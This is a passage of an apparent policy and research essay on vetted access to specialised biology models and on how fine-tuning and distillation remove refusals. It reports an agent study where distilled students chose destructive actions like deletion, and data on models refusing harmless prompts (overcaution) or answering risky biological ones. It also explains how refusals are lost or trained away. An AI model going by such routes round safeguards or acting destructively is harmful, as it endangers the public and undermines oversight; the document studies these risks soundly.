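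In an April article quoted by Currier (2026), the Time journalist Nikita Ostrovsky called the restricted releases of GPT-Rosalind, GPT-5.4-Cyber and Claude Mythos signs of a "new and concerning trend". One problem is that a private company decides which scientists can use its most capable biology model. OpenAI tells unsuccessful applicants to Rosalind Biodefense that it can't give detailed feedback, although they can revise and resubmit their proposals. Now that OpenAI charges for GPT-Rosalind, it also has a financial reason to approve paying customers and overlook their weaknesses.

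Governments sometimes take part in these decisions. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 in June to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Government involvement reduces the power of a single company, but it can exclude people in other ways, as the ban on foreign users did.

Vetted access is also harder for small laboratories to obtain. A large drug company already has compliance staff, access controls and procedures for reporting misconduct, but a six-person university group may have to rely on its university for these or do without the model. OpenAI has reduced this burden with managed workspaces and free seats. Its free plugin for searching more than 50 scientific databases and tools also works with its general models.

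Laboratories outside the US have fewer options. Since June they have been able to apply as organisations, and Rosalind Biodefense accepts qualified applicants from any country. But the academic plan, which offers up to a year of free use, is open only to laboratories at US universities. A laboratory in Nairobi doing ordinary genomics would therefore need a business agreement with OpenAI.

OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and offers trusted access to reduce it. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, the company also argues that it can make the models broadly available if it reserves the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities for trusted defenders. This is a good argument for some restrictions, but a less convincing defence of the US-only academic plan unless OpenAI can show that foreign universities are harder to check.

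### Evidence that vetting works

There is very little public evidence of how well vetting works. OpenAI has promised to evaluate its safeguards and publish high-level findings, but its biodefence plan contains no results on vetting. Neither the plan nor the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card reports how many applications OpenAI has rejected, how many customers it has suspended or how long it usually takes to act on a warning.

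OpenAI has been more open about testing the safeguards on its general models. For GPT-5.6, it spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for jailbreaks that would work on many kinds of request. But in April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complained that outsiders couldn't tell whether an earlier model's safeguards worked. That criticism concerned cybersecurity, but outsiders have even less information for judging the vetting of biologists.

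OpenAI could test its vetting in a similar way, by paying investigators to submit false applications and recording how many get through. It could also ask volunteers at approved companies to act as dishonest insiders, asking harmless questions designed to trigger the monitoring, and measure how long the monitoring takes to detect them. Without such tests, a record with no known misuse would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the checks had kept dangerous people out, that none had applied, or that OpenAI had failed to notice them.

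## Why skills pass to a specialised model when safeguards do not

If a dishonest user gets through vetting, the specialised model's own refusals may be the only protection left. Whether it still refuses depends on how the developer trained it. Distillation and fine-tuning teach by example, and in a specialist project almost every example shows how to do the work rather than when to decline it.

### What the student never sees

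Suppose a company distils a small biology model from a general model that has refusal training, blocking classifiers, account checks and monitoring. Account checks and monitoring leave no trace in the transfer set. If a classifier blocks an answer, the company's records show an error or a gap, which the program collecting the answers will normally skip. The student therefore can't learn these system-level safeguards, however many answers it trains on.

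The company can still put a classifier in front of the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested one, Llama-Guard-3-1B, in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. It blocked 1,085 of 1,100 dangerous medical requests, but also wrongly blocked 74 of 1,000 harmless clinical questions. The classifier checks each request before any model answers, so it would block the same requests for a student as for its teacher.

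Refusals are different because the teacher writes them, so they can end up in the transfer set. If the company collects the teacher's responses to 100,000 biology prompts and 500 are refusals, then refusals make up 0.5% of the student's training examples. They are also short. If a refusal takes 50 tokens and an ordinary answer takes 800, refusals account for only 25,000 of about 80 million tokens, or 0.03%. Many training programs average the loss over tokens, so the refusals have very little influence.

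The company may also discard the refusals. If it keeps only answers that a checker marks as correct, as FutureHouse did when it merged its chemistry specialists, the checker will reject refusals because they contain no answer to check. The student then trains on 99,500 helpful answers and no refusals. It loses almost no skill in biology, so the company can't tell from its test scores that anything is missing.

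Keeping the 500 refusals might not help much either. Working biologists rarely ask for help with weapons, so many of these refusals would probably be mistakes, such as declining a routine question about a virus. To learn when to refuse sensibly, the student needs examples of clearly dangerous requests that the teacher declined and similar but harmless ones that it answered. A list of ordinary laboratory questions contains few dangerous requests.

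Training on the teacher's probabilities could pass on more. Hinton's student models learned to recognise a digit that was absent from their training data, and a student model trained on biology might similarly learn something from the small probability its teacher gives to "I can't" at the start of an answer. On-policy distillation can teach refusals directly if some prompts are dangerous. If the student gives a probability of 0.9 to a first word that begins to comply, and the teacher gives that word 0.01, the penalty is ln(0.9) − ln(0.01), or about 4.5, which is a strong correction. But if every prompt is harmless, the student never starts a dangerous answer for the teacher to penalise.

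Many student models start as chat models that already refuse some requests, so it also matters whether the new training leaves those refusals intact.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues warned in the title of a 2023 paper that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". According to the summary by Gan, Li and Luo in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), the paper found that a few deliberately harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that ordinary collections of instructions and answers could weaken it too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites the same work and several later papers for the claim that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage safety. Screening training data for harmful text would not catch these examples, because they contain none.

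One of several proposed explanations is that refusal training is shallow. Gan and his co-authors cite a 2025 analysis which found that this training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If a model is choosing between opening with "I can't" and opening with the answer, and its logit for refusing is higher by 3, it will refuse about 95% of the time. If fine-tuning on direct answers then shifts the difference by 4 towards answering, it will refuse only about 27% of the time. The rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening, so a small change there can turn a refusal into several paragraphs of help.

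Another explanation is forgetting. Training changes whichever weights improve performance on the new task, and if the data contain no refusals, nothing in the training corrects changes that weaken the model's tendency to refuse. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view. It reports that attempts to get harmful answers from LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded more often after the models were trained on school mathematics, sentiment classification or computer code.

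The model may also learn to comply by default, because in most specialist data every request gets a direct and confident answer. Li, Sun and their co-authors suggest that medical fine-tuning reinforces this way of responding without strengthening refusals equally, and that unsafe answers also become more specific as a result.

These explanations are compatible. For example, a habit of answering directly could shift the first few tokens, and the result would look like forgetting. Together, they suggest that the subject of the training data may matter less than the absence of refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) offers some support for this, since medical data evidently weakened refusals no more than general data did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests fell to between 62% and 67% after harmless training on MedQA, a set of medical questions, and to between 60.5% and 65.5% after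 training on OpenOrca, a general set of instructions.

### Medical models

Li, Sun and colleagues provide the most striking comparison, using MedHarm, their benchmark of 1,100 medical requests in ten categories of serious harm. A model should refuse each request, respond cautiously or redirect the user to something safe. Language models drafted the requests, people with medical backgrounds corrected them, and GPT-5 judged the answers. An answer counted as unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, and as actionable if someone could use it directly to cause harm.

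| Model | Unsafe answers | Actionable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

The general model gave about 18 unsafe answers, UltraMedical about 673, and the other medical version about 53. Medical training therefore doesn't necessarily destroy refusals, and the researchers conclude that the outcome depends on what the fine-tuning optimises for as well as on the data. They don't isolate which part of UltraMedical's training caused the increase in unsafe answers.

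A different test reversed the result for UltraMedical. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had models control a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. They compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models, including the UltraMedical models, broke medical ethics less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models did better by 3.4 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451).

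The two tests may give different results because the general Llama models were much safer on one than on the other. On MedHarm, the general model almost always behaved safely, so fine-tuning could make it much worse. In the robot test, all 17 Llama models complied with more than 60% of the harmful instructions, with an average of 80.7%, so further training could hardly make them much worse. A fine-tuned model can therefore look safe by comparison simply because the general model was already poor at refusing that kind of request.

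Google's MedGemma is another partial exception. Gan, Li and Luo found that specialised models for mathematics and code had weaker safety, while MedGemma-1.5-4B remained well aligned. But in the robot test, an earlier MedGemma of the same size did worse than its general counterpart, while a version with 27 billion parameters did better. No simple rule about medicine, model size or developer fits all these results.

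There is less evidence from biology and chemistry. FutureHouse made ether0 by training a Mistral model on chemistry, then trained it to refuse, so ether0's refusals don't show how the chemistry training affected those of the original model. The medical results are the closest evidence available, and medical knowledge is also dual-use.

### Distilled models

Fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers can do the same damage. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on five sets of prompts. One of the three most vulnerable families was DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

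The worst case was a student that began as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one test with adversarial prompts, the original model gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time and the distilled version 58.6%. Because this compares the student with the original model rather than with its teacher, it is evidence that distillation can remove refusals a student already had, which is worse than failing to pass on new ones.

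The scoring may exaggerate the change slightly. A response counted as unsafe if either the final answer or the reasoning before it was unsafe, but the original Llama writes no separate reasoning, so it was scored on its answers alone. In a comparison of four other models, counting the reasoning raised the average unsafe rate by about half, from 10.8% to 16.3%, which is too small an effect to explain a sevenfold increase.

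Some students were safer than the models they came from. On a different set of prompts, the distilled version of Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses 9.0% of the time, against 16.1% for the ordinary version. Under a stronger attack, the rates were almost equal, at 37.3% and 36.5%. A student based on Qwen2.5-32B also gained some resistance. DeepSeek built it from a model without instruction training, which may have refused few requests to begin with. But a student with 14 billion parameters that started the same way hardly improved, so the starting point isn't the whole explanation.

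Li, Zhen and colleagues conclude that simple distillation of reasoning generally weakens safety, and that developers should make safety an explicit goal of distillation. The Qwen results suggest that the loss is not inevitable. To find out what protected those students, researchers would need to distil the same model several times, changing only the number of refusals in the transfer set.

Counting refusals can also miss subtler harm. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to decide whether a question about people of different groups called for treating them differently. The teacher received the correct decision and wrote a short explanation for the student to copy. The original model got 39.0% of the decisions right, partly because it often refused or gave no clear answer. Distillation raised accuracy to about 68%, but some of the student's explanations became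 more harmful, a change the paper calls harm drift.

In one example, a Catholic diocese is hiring a director of religious education. The original model gave a harmless but wrong answer, saying that religion should play no part in the decision. The distilled student correctly said that the diocese could prefer a Catholic, but added that Catholics had superior moral understanding. The researchers had told the teacher to avoid harmful content, but some still got through in some sensitive cases.

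Pan and colleagues then retrained the student on safer explanations. This cut harm-drift cases by 72.6% and left accuracy at 68.8%. However, they say the repaired cases came from the test questions, so the reduction on new questions could be smaller. On 280 separate open-ended questions, the refusal rate fell from 34.3% to 3.0%, while the share of appropriate answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%. Many of the lost refusals had been mistakes. A drop in refusals after specialisation is therefore a problem only if the model has stopped refusing requests it should refuse, which a single overall rate doesn't measure.

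### Unsafe habits that survive filtering

Developers often rely on filtering to keep bad behaviour out of a transfer set. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether that works for AI agents. The researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the teacher, on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete a file or close an account. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or named a destructive tool, which left between 64 and 245 plans in each of three runs. They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

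The test gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or choose a reversible option like archiving. In one version, the student only wrote a plan. In the other, it could investigate first, and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

| Model | Chose a destructive action first, in a written plan | Destroyed something, when actions took effect |
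|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to choose reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The two control students show that distillation caused some of the increase in written plans by teaching the student to commit to an action immediately. When the models could investigate first, the controls stayed much closer to the original model. The deleting teacher's student still destroyed something in a third of its attempts, having learned a preference for destruction from plans that contained no destructive actions.

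The size of the effect is very uncertain. In written plans, the three runs gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Checking the filtered plans with another AI model removed only one more out of 1,200, and the average rate afterwards was 41.8%. The student's default behaviour had changed, but it still obeyed clear prohibitions almost every time.

### Subliminal learning

Dang and colleagues describe their result as a case of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In a simple example from *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model that its favourite colour is emerald and have it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers but never shown the instruction becomes more likely to name emerald as its own favourite.

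Cloud and colleagues, who identified the effect, found that it depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Their theory helps to explain why. Let θ be the weights both models start with, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. In a simplified version of the argument, the student takes a small training step, of size η, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's:

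teacher's weights = θ + Δ

student's step = η × JᵀJΔ

movement towards the teacher = Δ · (student's step) = η × |JΔ|²

The last line is a square, so it can't be negative. Whatever the training data are about, a small enough step moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, and some of that movement can carry the trait. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different too, so the result is no longer a square and the step could move the student toward the teacher or away from it.

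The requirement that teacher and student have the same starting weights now looks too strict. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues for it, on the grounds that the student has to trace the patterns in the numbers back to the same trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) still gave a shared base model as the condition in November. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small models a preference for an animal and trained students on their number sequences. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did. The typical gain among those students was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when teacher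 and student were the same model.

Sharing a starting model mattered even less in on-policy distillation, where it gave no consistent advantage. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities acquired its animal preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Tang and colleagues had removed mentions of the animal from the text, but the teacher's probabilities for animal words still carried much of the preference. Most of their detailed tests used models with only 160 million parameters, and a preference for bears is very different from a dangerous habit.

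A company that distils one version of its own model into another can meet both conditions for strong transfer, because the versions can share a starting model and the company can use the teacher's probabilities. Someone who covertly copies Claude into a different model usually meets neither. Hidden traits may therefore be a bigger concern in authorised distillation, even though the company has more control over everything else.

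In principle, caution could pass to a student as recklessness can. Dang and colleagues found that the student of a cautious teacher chose a reversible action in 82.7% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But they had filtered out only destructive language, so the student may simply have imitated cautious plans that it could see.

A refusal is also harder to pass on than a general preference, because a preference affects every answer the teacher writes, while refusals mostly appear when someone asks for something dangerous. The closest test used a teacher that learned to be destructive mainly when a certain phrase appeared. Its students inherited none of this behaviour, with changes of one percentage point or less. The teacher had learned the rule imperfectly, so the result is weak evidence, but it fits the account of the 100,000 biology prompts.

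### How far this applies to frontier developers

Most of these experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and often nobody tried to restore the refusals afterwards. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to keep refusing help with weaponisation. The experiments are a good guide to what specialised training can do when a developer adds no further safety training, but not to how often safeguards will fail when a company repeats that training.

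The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are less fragile. Nakao and Takemoto found that larger and newer open models complied with fewer harmful instructions. Li, Zhen and colleagues found no consistent relationship with size, and in most of the open families they tested, the larger models were more vulnerable. The Llama student whose unsafe responses rose sevenfold had 70 billion parameters, more than any other distilled model they discuss by name. A bigger model has more capacity to store both skills and refusals, but it can't learn from refusals that are missing from its transfer set.

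Commercial developers' models generally commit fewer violations. In the robot test, the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open ones. The comparison covers finished models, so it can't show how much of the safeguards was lost during training and then repaired by each company. It may also include the effect of the companies' own classifiers, but only where these operate through the service the researchers used.

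MedHarm suggests that safety training can be uneven even within one company. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the requests. The newer GPT-5.5, the parent of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, did so for 4.1%, which is still low but about 20 times higher. An average can also hide a serious weakness in one field. xAI's Grok 4.3 gave unsafe answers to only 8.7% of all requests, but to 75.5% of those about chemical and biological weapons. That category makes up a tenth of the test and produced nearly nine-tenths of the model's failures. A developer that checked a derived biology model with a general refusal test could miss such a weakness.

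Developers can correct missing refusals, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes putting refusals back by editing the weights directly. But someone first has to notice that the refusals are missing, and outside testers might never examine a smaller or cheaper derived model.

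## How much dangerous capability specialised models add

A specialised model that has lost its refusals is dangerous only if it knows something harmful that people couldn't easily find elsewhere, and only if they can act on its answers. Evaluators therefore need to measure the model's knowledge, its willingness to answer, and its uplift, which is the difference it makes to what a person can do. Most published scores cover knowledge and willingness but not uplift.

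### What a test score measures

If a test gives no credit for refusals, the score is a product:

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that answers half the questions on a biology test and gets 90% of those right scores 45%, the same as a model that answers every question and gets 45% right. But someone who got past the first model's refusals might have an adviser that is right nine times out of ten, while the second model has no refusals to get past. In the same way, GPT-Rosalind-6 could outscore GPT-6 Astra with identical weights by refusing fewer questions.

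Neither factor in the product involves a user. In a typical benchmark, an expert writes a precise question and the tester marks the model's answer. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and then do the work by hand. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats uplift studies as separate evidence from tests of knowledge, practical skill or refusal. It also describes uplift studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, which helps explain why benchmarks dominate the debate.

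### How willing existing models are

BioTIER, built at SecureBio, tests models' willingness to answer prompts. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from an ordinary user, because they concern either catastrophic misuse or dual-use research that only verified scientists should get help with. The other 144 are harmless, though many are deliberately close to what a model should refuse. The team gave every prompt to each of 52 models ten times.

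| Model | Weights | Refused the 398 risky prompts | Answered the 144 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | Closed | 67.2% | About 98% or more |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | About 98% or more |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | Under 30% | 95% to 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused more of the risky prompts than any other open-weight model but still answered over half of them. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts, mostly on borderline subjects.

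Kimi K2.5 comes from Moonshot AI, one of the three companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. Its refusal rate is less than a third of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which is consistent with a copied model picking up skills without the refusals. But the rate was also low for models from the French company Mistral, which Anthropic didn't accuse. They refused only about 10% of the risky prompts, so some developers may simply put little effort into biological refusals.

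A model's willingness to answer can also change quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models on 2 July, GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, while that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July came from Google's service around the model, whereas none had in May.

The results also show that a new, more permissive model adds little if all it offers is willingness to answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, and adding five more permissive models raised the total to 388. So a person who only wants a reply can already get one to almost any prompt on the list.

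However, the graders checked only whether a reply contained the kind of information requested, not whether it was accurate or usable. A specialised model could still add danger by giving correct answers where DeepSeek-V3.1 gives wrong ones. Anyone trying to misuse biology would probably find correct answers much harder to get than a model that will answer.

### OpenAI's worst-case assessment

OpenAI studied this problem while deciding whether to release the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. Even in the worst case they considered, the model scored lower overall than o3 on OpenAI's tests, and the company had rated o3 below High. They also confirmed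 that someone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, so gpt-oss-120b's 47.1% describes only the model as released.

The finding is reassuring about one release, but it depends on what other open models could do in mid-2025. If every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each can truthfully report a small increase while the overall level of dangerous capability keeps rising. OpenAI's definition of High capability avoids this problem because it compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

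Specialisation in one field doesn't necessarily raise the risk in another. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a model specialised in programming. Meta tested the model's knowledge of biology and its ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, and judged that an open release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophic chemical or biological harm. A model with extra training in laboratory work needs its own assessment, because that training is meant to improve the skills that the biological tests measure.

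### Novices at a screen and in the laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 measured uplift directly, by comparing novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, and got very different results.

| | On-screen study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Difficult biology questions, analysis and coding | Five practical tasks over eight weeks |
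| Models | General models, mostly from the first half of 2025 | General models from mid-2025 |
| Effect of access to models | 4.16 times as accurate | About 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The on-screen study is Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Experts working without AI were scored on four of its eight sets of tasks, and novices with models beat them on three of those four. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which somewhat favours the novices in this comparison. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, but each alternated between working with and without models, which controls for differences in ability.

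The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate what its users will achieve, even on tasks done entirely on a screen. Despite safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial whose participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and worked on tasks modelled on producing a virus. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to measuring the effect of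 the models' knowledge than that of their safeguards.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

It would be wrong to conclude that the models were useless. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 40.4% of the group with models and 18.8% of the other group would finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The more detailed results mostly favoured the models:

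- In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, and they succeeded about six days sooner.
- The team tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate at 21 of them.
- An analysis that pooled all five tasks, which the team added after the trial, estimated that access to a model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely.

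That last estimate has a wide interval. If novices complete a task 20% of the time without a model, the estimate implies about 28% with one, but the data are consistent with anything from 15% to 52%. Hong and colleagues put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect in 2025 than against a modest one.

The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous process, as a real project would. Succeeding in it was therefore easier than succeeding in the real world, and it couldn't measure any help a model might give with planning and organisation.

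The obvious explanation for the gap between the two studies is that much of the difficulty begins after a novice has an answer. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Some of the gap may also come from the different participants and measures, since one study scored answers and the other scored completed laboratory work. Progress in AI can't explain it, because the two studies used similar models.

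### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

A later analysis suggests that bad answers contributed more to the problem than it first seemed. In the trial's DNA assembly task, 60 participants using models requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of these requests as correct. Only 12 participants finished the task, so the other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed at the lab work.

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND checked the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that many people had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In their final attempts, 27 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than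 21% (12 of 56).

The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who recognised the right plan may also have worked more carefully. But the analysis attributes much of the failure to the advice participants followed, which was frequently wrong, rather than to how they carried it out. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If so, a trial with current models could well find more uplift.

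This matters for specialised models because their extra training is meant to improve their knowledge of biology. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a biology-specific system that makes significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing procedures. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also improved most over its parent model in laboratory troubleshooting. However, the trial's participants used only general models, so it is still a guess that a specialised model would have helped more of them finish.

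Researchers also disagree about how hard laboratory skill is to acquire. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, for skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection.

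The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the participants without AI completed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be much harder for them. But under 7% of either group completed all three core tasks, so most beginners can still fail a project even if each skill it requires is learnable.

Automation could also lower the barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a system in Shanghai in which AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. The user needs less practical skill, but people still had to build the laboratory, prepare and restock its supplies, and deal with some of the equipment failures. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system.

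### Biological design tools

The narrow design tools that biologists use are usually smaller than language models, and developers often publish them in full. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-based biological tools across 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools examined in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. If these percentages refer to the same 57 tools, as seems likely, 13 tools had high potential for misuse and eight of those were fully open source. The figure of 13 is small, and it is more useful for policy than the total of 1,107 tools, most of which nobody has assessed in such detail. The report also cites a survey of 375 tools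 in which only 3% had any safeguards.

These tools usually have no built-in refusals, so a developer worried about misuse has to restrict the tool or withhold details of how it works. AI agents may be making these measures less effective. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to rebuild part of a published tool, giving them either the paper or just its abstract, the original training data, one graphics chip and 12 hours without internet access. It scored each copy as a percentage of the original's performance on one measure.

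| Agent's model | Closed molecular design tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | Looked up known structures instead |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |

These figures are averages of three attempts with the full paper. ProteinMPNN designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools, generates new protein structures. No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. Copying the other two tools was cheap, at an average of about $13 per attempt for the closed tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

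The result for the closed tool is the most relevant to restricted access, because its developers had published a description of it but not its code or weights. Agents given only the abstract did as well as those given the full paper, so withholding the technical details gave this tool almost no protection on the function tested.

There are several reasons not to generalise too far. Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied the training data, which an outsider might not have. They tested narrow functions, and scoring over 100% on one measure doesn't make a copy a better tool. They also found moderate evidence that the agents had remembered published code for the two open tools. Even so, a general coding model can evidently make some specialised biological tools on request. If the person asking already has suitable data, an official specialised version adds less to the risk.

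### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what would exist without it. The disagreement over distillation is largely about how big this risk is.

The Frontier Model Forum emphasises the transfer of capability. Someone copying a model doesn't have to ask it for anything dangerous, because mathematical and scientific reasoning are common targets, and the Forum warns that copying them may affect fields relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It says more firmly that distilled models keep strong programming abilities while learning little, if any, of the original's safety training. It gives no measurements of either effect.

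In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) accepts that mass distillation deserves a response but doubts that anyone knows how much it contributes to the danger. Distillation might bring a weaker developer close to the frontier, or it might mostly help small models. His main example is DeepSeek, which accounted for very few of the exchanges that Anthropic reported, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. Until there is better evidence, he wants governments to concentrate on fraudulent accounts and evasion of access controls.

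The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Google have reported similar efforts, so DeepSeek might have learned more from other teacher models.

His broader doubt, that one more copied model may change little, is harder to dismiss. Open models already answer most risky questions, much of biology is in published papers, and the only large laboratory trial found modest uplift at most. But open models may answer wrongly, a novice may be unable to find or understand the right paper, and the trial used models that are now more than a year old.

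Specialised models may also add different amounts of dangerous capability for novices and experts. A novice in the trial could fail at several points where no written answer would help. A trained biologist can already get past most of these points and might need help with only one unfamiliar problem. A specialised model's advantage over a general open model could therefore matter more to the biologist, but neither uplift study tested trained biologists with AI.

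### Evidence that would settle it

Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, whether it transfers or removes safeguards, whether existing open-weight models offer the same uplift, and which kinds of access to a model matter most.

Researchers could study how distillation affects capability and safeguards without human participants. They would train two student models from the same starting model with the same amount of data and computing power, one on a frontier model's answers and the other on material from public sources. They would then compare the students' accuracy on risk tests, accounting for refusals, and separately compare what the students refuse. If the two were equally accurate, distillation would have added little dangerous knowledge,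 regardless of its effect on refusals.

Measuring uplift requires human participants. A useful trial would randomly assign them to the internet alone, the best open-weight model, or a specialised model, and give them all the same safe laboratory tasks. The difference in performance between the two groups with models would be the specialised model's marginal contribution. Running the trial separately with novices and trained biologists would show whether that contribution depends on skill.

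Such a trial would need roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. This estimate comes from a standard calculation, assuming that 6.6% of the control group succeeds, as in the 2025 trial, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13.2%. Measuring progress through intermediate steps would reduce the number of people needed, because far more people get partway than finish.

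The results could also show that both sides are partly right. Suppose the group with the open model and the group with the specialised model both did three times as well as the group with only the internet. The specialised model's marginal risk would then be close to zero, as a sceptic might expect, but only because anyone who had downloaded the open model already had the same dangerous capability.

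## Keeping dangerous capability out and refusals in

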